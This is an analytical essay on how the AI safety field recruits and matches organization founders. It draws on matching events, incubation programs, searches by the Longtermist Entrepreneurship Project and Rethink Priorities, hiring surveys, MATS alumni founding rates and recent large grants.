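Social events are the least intensive form of matching. AI Safety Founders held one in San Francisco that drew 50 people, with Seldon Lab, BlueDot Impact and the research organization Apart as sponsors. The hosts grouped people working on similar problems so they could skip the small talk, and also offered a database of vetted founders. At a smaller event, *AI Safety Co-Founder Matching*, the plan was for each person to talk to about 15 others for two minutes each, then continue with whomever they liked. AI Safety Founders also ran an *AI Startup Sprint*, where 17 people developed and pitched ideas. One attraction was the chance to meet a co-founder.

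Two minutes is enough to learn what someone works on and whether they want to start an organization, though far too short to judge them as a partner. The 2022 group spent weeks together before discovering that half its members didn't want to be founders, which they could have learned in an evening at an event like this. Grouping people by problem also makes it easier for them to agree on a first piece of joint work. The organizers could measure their success by asking a month later who had worked with someone they met, since attendance shows only that people are looking for co-founders.

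### Strangers or acquaintances, idea first or team first

| | 2022 group | BlueDot, first week | BlueDot, late 2026 | Catalyze, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know each other? | The chosen pair did | They came as individuals | Yes, in most cases | They mostly came as individuals |
| Which came first? | The idea | Neither | The team | Often a participant's own idea |
| Time together before the decision | One call, 45 minutes and a weekend | Up to five days | Five days, plus any earlier work | Several weeks of online projects |
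| Pairs | One, which separated when it dropped the idea | None expected by staff | No published figure | Four organizations with two or three founders; at least two partnerships ended |

None of these cases is a clear example of two strangers who met through a program and were still running an AI safety organization together two years later, though Wiser Human may become one. The lack of examples isn't strong evidence against matching strangers, because so few people have tried it and Catalyze's other teams may include successes that nobody has described. But both the 2022 group and BlueDot ended up relying on people who already knew each other, though neither had planned to.

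Starting with an idea lets everyone test the same plan, and people who don't care about it can leave. But the idea may be the only thing the partners share. When Laine and Putz rejected theirs, they had no second project that both wanted. Mehta, by contrast, kept the same idea through three partnerships. Mehta cared more about the product than the organization, which made it hard to change course in response to feedback.

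Starting with a team avoids this as long as the partners agree on which problems matter, but they can spend months looking for something to do. Charity Entrepreneurship dealt with both risks by asking for preferences about partners and ideas every week, so that neither became fixed before the other. A simpler safeguard is to ask each pair, before they commit, what they would do together if the first plan failed. Two people who can't name anything might still do a good three-month project, but they probably shouldn't set up an organization yet.

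More time together doesn't guarantee a lasting match either. Mehta and Thibodeau worked together for about eight months. How people spend the time probably matters more than how long they spend. In 2022, participants spent most of the sessions inventing tasks and planning. Customer interviews, a funding application or a first experiment would have shown how each person handled work that mattered to someone outside the group.

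### Learning from programs without a comparison group

None of these programs followed similar people who looked for a co-founder without the program's help, so their reports can't show how many matches, organizations or dollars the programs added. The reports are still enough to answer some smaller questions.

Even without a comparison group, a report can show that a step didn't work for the people who took it. BlueDot's staff wanted a pair from seven people and saw that they wouldn't get one. The 2022 group chose a partnership that rested on earlier work, so little of the match can be attributed to its seven weeks of tests. These reports are also more believable because BlueDot and Mehta had little to gain from describing what went wrong, while a program raising money has a reason to lead with its best numbers.

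Accounts of failures are also a biased sample. Mehta wrote a detailed account because the organization was closing. Founders whose partnership is going well may be too busy to write about it, and others may separate quietly to protect each other's reputation. The published stories could therefore make matching look better or worse than it is.

Catalyze could learn more by comparing its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected. There must have been some, since more than 200 people applied for a small number of places. A year later, it could ask both groups whether they had a co-founder, how they had met and whether they were still working together. If 50 percent of participants had a co-founder by then, compared with 30 percent of similar people who weren't admitted, a program would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 20 participants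 per cohort, that would take four or five cohorts, or fewer from each program if several pooled their results.

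## Founder searches, surveys and headcounts: how many candidates there are

Matching co-founders only works if enough people want to start an organization and could run it well. Between 2020 and 2023, two teams searched for such people, and both found fewer than they had hoped.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021. They wanted more people to start "longtermist" organizations, which try to improve humanity's long-term future, for example by reducing risks from AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the project, which used about two staff-years and $300,000.

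In June 2020, the team surveyed people who saw themselves as current or possible founders. More than 250 replied, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. The team had promoted the survey only moderately and suspected it had missed many people.

If three in ten respondents had each kind of experience and the two were unrelated, only about 23 of 250 people would have both. So the survey result is roughly what one would expect even if each kind of experience were fairly common.

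That fall, the team ran a ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people who had not settled on an idea. One dropped out, and the rest ended up as five individuals and two pairs. Five of these seven groups asked for up to $100,000 in funding. Funders turned down two and made three offers: $53,000 to research physical protections such as cleaner air, $30,000 to explore outreach work, and an invitation to apply for $16,000 toward a career change. The first recipient accepted, and the team expected the other two to decline. The fellowship cost about $80,000.

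The funders did not fully trust the fellows to carry out their ideas unsupervised. The team later admitted that its enthusiasm for the fellows had kept it from challenging them enough about the limits of their expertise.

In spring 2021, the team started from ideas instead of people. It picked 15, looked for a respected adviser for each, and approached 50 possible founders. About 90 percent replied, and 12 (24 percent) applied to lead a project. Every idea, including those that needed specialized experience, had at least some promising candidates. But an adviser evaluated candidates for only one idea. The others stalled because advisers lost enthusiasm, the ideas needed more work, or the team couldn't promise continued support.

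A simple shortage of people does not easily explain the two results. The team found fewer than 25 people who seemed ready when it asked people to describe themselves. When it approached specific people about specific projects, about a quarter applied, and the team ran out of usable ideas before it ran out of candidates.

The project closed mainly because it lost its founders. One left for a job, another went to graduate school, and the third did not want to run it alone. The team was also unsure how valuable the work was, and said some of the three might have stayed if it had looked more promising.

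One commenter, An1lam, thought the team had not been entrepreneurial enough. An1lam argued that an incubator would hardly be needed if plenty of people had strong records in both fields, so the team should have taken more risks on junior people. As far as An1lam knew, the founders of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had not started a similar organization before. Y Combinator's pool of founders had also been small at first, and the accelerator helped it grow. An1lam thought the team exaggerated the danger of harmful projects and valued research and strategic thinking over trying things quickly.

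Leung replied that the team had meant only that few people were ready to found something substantial right away, which was why it favored ways of building experience, such as a community for founders or a host organization that employs them. Another commenter pointed out that Dropbox's founders could become the world's experts on online file storage just by working on it, and that their failure would have done little harm, while neither is true of AI or biology.

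An1lam's examples are organizations that succeeded, so they show that first-time founders can do well but not how often they do. The survey doesn't show this either, because it counted people who already had experience, not people who could acquire it. The fellowship was a small test of less experienced founders, and one accepted grant among nine people is a poor result. But the fellows worked only 16 hours a week and had to find an idea, test it and persuade funders within ten weeks.

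### Rethink Priorities' search in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, made the second attempt. Its Existential Security Team looked for projects that would reduce catastrophic risks and for founders to run them, and narrowed its focus to AI after a couple of months. The work took about 2.5 staff-years between April and December 2023. The team listed around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, and searched for founders for four. The search ended with one founding team, which was due to start in January 2024 on a project preparing university students for careers in US policy. The Existential Security Team also ran an AI advocacy project itself.

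These numbers are better evidence about the ideas than about the founders, because staff dropped 296 of the 300 ideas before looking for anyone to lead them and carried out a full, formal search for only one project.

Ben Snodin, who led the team, gave several reasons why the pool of potential founders for AI projects was narrow. Most of the projects had no product and got little quick feedback, which made business experience less relevant. Founders needed to know a lot about AI risk and to know the right people. They also needed to be strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks, because the projects could easily do harm. The team had at first hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety organizations grew, but these people seemed poorly suited to the work.

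Knowledge, contacts and motivation usually come together, because people who have worked on AI risk for years tend to have all three. Requiring all of them therefore mostly limits the pool to people already in the field, and few of those have run anything. The team looking for someone to lead the policy careers project found few candidates who knew much about policy careers.

Snodin was not very confident in this assessment. The team had done only one full search, and it could offer founders little financial security, which may have put off the most experienced people. Money was scarce in general, and funders had a higher bar than Snodin expected and took longer to decide. They also doubted that incubation worked, partly because they thought founders might do better with their own ideas.

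The team was also generalist and knew less about AI risk than about some other areas. It did not try several approaches that Snodin considered promising, including approaching traditional entrepreneurs, designing projects around an excellent person, and paying somebody for a year to explore an area. Several promising founders who were already well connected in the field asked for help uninvited, but the team could do little for them. This suggests that it found few founders partly because it was looking for people to take on its own ideas.

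Snodin expected funding to improve within a year or two, and it did. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. If money had been the main obstacle, there should now be many good proposals.

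In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team wrote in late 2025 that funders were receiving no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. The gaps included software to keep AI models confidential while they run, better reporting of AI incidents, and technology to verify international treaties.

### What headcounts and surveys can measure

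By one count, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21 percent a year. The count left out many academics and others who do safety work but call it something else.

There are many more newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the total in the 2025 count, although some people may complete more than one fellowship.

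Senior people are harder to find. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that organizations had too few experienced researchers to supervise more juniors. They therefore hired people who could already work independently, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. In June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* counted 69 openings at eight organizations. Of these, 46 percent had a senior title and 6 percent were open to people early in their careers.

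It is tempting to conclude that founders must be scarce too, but surveys of employers are a poor way to find out. No organization advertises a vacancy for the person who will start a different one. The MATS study of hiring needs in 2024 shows the problem clearly. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, drew on 31 interviews and divided researchers into three types:

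- Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results.
- Amplifiers know enough about research to be useful, but are best at managing people and projects.

Organizations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted to hire Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. The smaller organizations had little interest in hiring another Connector because a Connector had usually founded the organization to pursue a particular idea. Vacancies alone therefore understate how useful Connectors are to the field.

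Interviewees also suggested that demand was low because most aspiring Connectors weren't good enough. One complained that there were many "idea guys" without very good ideas. Most of those who discussed how to recognize a strong Connector thought it took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Developing one takes even longer because, as yams and colleagues found, people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing so with others who are busy and hard to reach. A program can't produce more research leads quickly by advertising.

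By late 2025, most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the routine experimental work. If they are right, existing organizations will compete harder for the people most likely to found new research groups.

Leading AI safety organizations already compete for operators who could be one half of a founding pair. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor Barnes (2025) reports on a survey of people running these organizations, who had trouble finding great chiefs of staff. Barnes thought "organisation-building skills" best described what the role needed. An operator who would make a good co-founder probably has the same skills.

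80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists founders, executives and research managers among the people the field lacks. 80,000 Hours based the list on a conversation with Ryan Kidd and found that other leaders agreed with him. Kidd also gave directional guidance on Teichman's study and co-wrote the 2024 study. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the review relies on what Kidd and MATS have published. Several reports of a shortage therefore come from closely connected people, who could share the same blind spots.

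That author, who had been around AI safety for four months, found no solid evidence that there are too few founders. The author only guesses at how many organizations people start each year (low tens), how many survive (fewer) and how many achieve much (perhaps a few). The author suspects the field could use more founders, but thinks it's also possible that there are enough and they lack support.

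### How many researchers become founders

MATS alumni are the best group for estimating how many researchers go on to found something. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that it had supported 446 fellows over four years and that about 10 percent of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. If that percentage applied to all 446, it would be about 45 people. But Kidd applied the same percentage only to alumni from before 2025, and said they had founded "orgs or teams". Starting a team inside an existing organization demands much less of a founder than starting a new organization. In a later call, MATS described the startups as "active", which would exclude any that had closed.

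Even so, 10 percent is high for people whom MATS mostly selected for research, and there are fewer organizations than founders if some alumni founded together. A large fellowship might be a better source of founders than a call for people who already see themselves as founders. If just 1 percent of the fellows expected to graduate in 2026 started an organization, there would be 20 to 25 new ones, about as many as the review's author thinks appear in a year. But graduates of other programs may start organizations at a much lower rate than MATS alumni. MATS now offers a track for "entrepreneurial generalists" who want to launch something, so it could compare how often they and its researchers become founders.

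In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd uses growth rates to support his case for more founders. Applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 50 percent a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing 25 percent a year. If both rates continued for eight years, there would be about 26 times as many mentor applications but six times as many researchers. Kidd would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger over that period, which requires growth of 33 to 78 percent a year.

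Kidd infers that a shortage of founders and training programs is holding the field back. The figures suggest that something other than a lack of interest is limiting growth. But mentor applications may have risen partly because MATS became better known, and many applicants may not be able to supervise well. A shortage of excellent research leads would produce much the same figures as a shortage of founders.

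### Company pay and a $160 million grant

Many of the most experienced people work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving thinks many people could have more impact by starting their own projects, especially staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. It now encourages the organizations it funds to budget for higher salaries.

Salary is only part of what these people would give up. Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, but wrote in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it won't match the company shares that frontier laboratories offer. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $400,000 and receives shares worth another $600,000 a year. If a program matched only the salary, the engineer would still give up 60 percent of their income by joining.

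Shares can also make it easier for employees to leave, because someone who can sell them may be able to live on a nonprofit salary for years. A stock market listing could therefore lead to more founders as well as more donations. Whether shares do more to keep a person or to help them leave probably depends on how many they would lose by leaving that year.

Resolution's founding shows that money is not much of a limit for a founder with a strong record. Its founder, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution began in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), and announced its $160 million grant in July. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant, its largest ever for AI safety, six weeks after their first conversation. The same amount would fund 80 to 800 of Tailwind's pre-seed grants.

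But $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power is needed. So even with this leader and budget, Coefficient Giving was not certain that Resolution could find enough people to spend the money on. Resolution wants a "critical mass" of world-class researchers, and some of those it hires might otherwise have founded their own groups. Others may start organizations later because they learned how to run research at Resolution. It would take several years to find out which happens more often.

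A strong record in another field can be enough to get a founder funded. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Funders can easily recognize a record like his, but a capable manager from an insurance company has no comparable credential.

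### Too few people, better jobs elsewhere or a narrow search

The shortage could mean that few people are able to found these organizations, that those who are able prefer other jobs, or that programs look in too few places.

The evidence that few people could do the job is strongest for research leads, who take years to develop and are hard to recognize, and weaker for other founders. Several of the gaps Coefficient Giving listed resemble work that people in older professions already do. Security engineers work on confidential computing, and accident investigators run reporting systems. A founder from one of these professions would have to learn about AI risk but would not have to invent a research agenda.

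Some people turn down founding for other work. In the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, one of the three organizers left for a job, and two of the three funding offers seemed likely to go unused. A commenter asked whether larger grants would have made a difference. Someone involved replied that the funders had more money available, but was unsure whether it would have changed anyone's mind. These cases are weak evidence about people at frontier companies, who have far more to give up.

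There is some good evidence that programs search too narrowly. Snodin's team never approached traditional entrepreneurs, and a quarter of the people the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project contacted were willing to apply. Coefficient Giving's governance and policy head thinks it has also succeeded by planning a project, looking for a suitable founder and persuading them to take the money. But this takes much more staff time than reviewing applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving notes that a shortage of founders is another constraint, but that grantmakers can use their time to increase the number of founders.

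Readers of the review also complained that searches were too narrow. Its author had written that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside AI safety. When one reader questioned this, the author explained that such people exist but have no shared community or job title through which a recruiter could find them. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that tens of thousands of people do such work in environmental, labor, religious and other movements, and that many of their networks are on sites like LinkedIn. A third objected that most opportunities go to people in the US and Europe. If these critics are right, some of the apparent shortage of people exists because too few recruiters know where to look.

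Programs are now trying remedies for each of these problems.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What programs offer |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's Navigators | Able people prefer other jobs | The participant's current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years |
| Tailwind's scouts and referral bounty | Programs search too narrowly | Payment for successful referrals, plus direct outreach |
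| BlueDot Impact's referral fee | Programs search too narrowly | $2,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's recruiters | Programs search too narrowly | Staff who look for someone to lead a particular project |
| Spin-outs from existing groups | Few people can do everything alone | Staff, contacts and administration from the host |
| Hiring managers from other fields | Few people in AI safety have run large teams | Senior jobs that require little experience with AI |

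Most of these efforts are too new to have results. Coefficient Giving has not reported the size of Tailwind's bounty or how many founders its scouts have found, and the first Navigators cohort has not yet produced organizations that anyone could judge.

Coefficient Giving designed Navigators for people with good jobs. The program matches salaries, allows remote work and sometimes part-time participation, and helps people who don't find a suitable project find another role. This removes much of the financial risk that Snodin's team couldn't cover. But the program doesn't sponsor visas, so foreigners whose right to stay depends on their employer may be unable to move for it, although they can take part from their home country.

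A referral bounty rewards people for thinking about whom they know, which is useful if good candidates haven't heard of a program, but it won't make a reluctant engineer leave a laboratory. It could also lead scouts to suggest familiar names, because those people are the most likely to win a grant and earn the scout a payment. Coefficient Giving could counter this by paying more for candidates none of its grantmakers know. It could also ask founders whether they had planned to apply before the referral, to see whether the bounty adds anyone.

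Founders of spin-outs need fewer skills at the start. Rethink Priorities moved in this direction after its search, and began to consider running important projects itself instead of looking for outside founders by default. Snodin had noticed that many ideas needed an existing team to adopt them more than a new organization. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, partly to incubate new organizations. Kairos began only in mid-2024, so its staff will be helping others start organizations while still learning to run a fast-growing one themselves. Spin-outs may also share their host's opinions about what matters, in which case they would do little to help if the whole field is overlooking something.

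Hiring experienced managers from elsewhere would add people whom the research fellowships don't produce. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a leading organization, even without much direct experience of AI, and that good research managers don't have to be great researchers. Snodin thinks founders need deep knowledge of AI risk, which seems to conflict with this, but an outside manager could join an established group or pair up with a researcher.

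Getting such people into the field is difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 professionals who averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and operations. They called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. A count of the field would leave out people who gave up trying to enter it, so their absence could easily be mistaken for a lack of ability.

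Programs could learn which problem matters most by recording why their searches fail. Suppose experts name 100 people who could lead a particular project, scouts contact all of them, and 10 apply. If 60 of the others say they can't afford the pay cut, better terms would help. If 60 had never considered AI safety but would like to hear more, the program should widen its search. If the experts can name only eight people, the program may need to train people or change the project so that more people could lead it.
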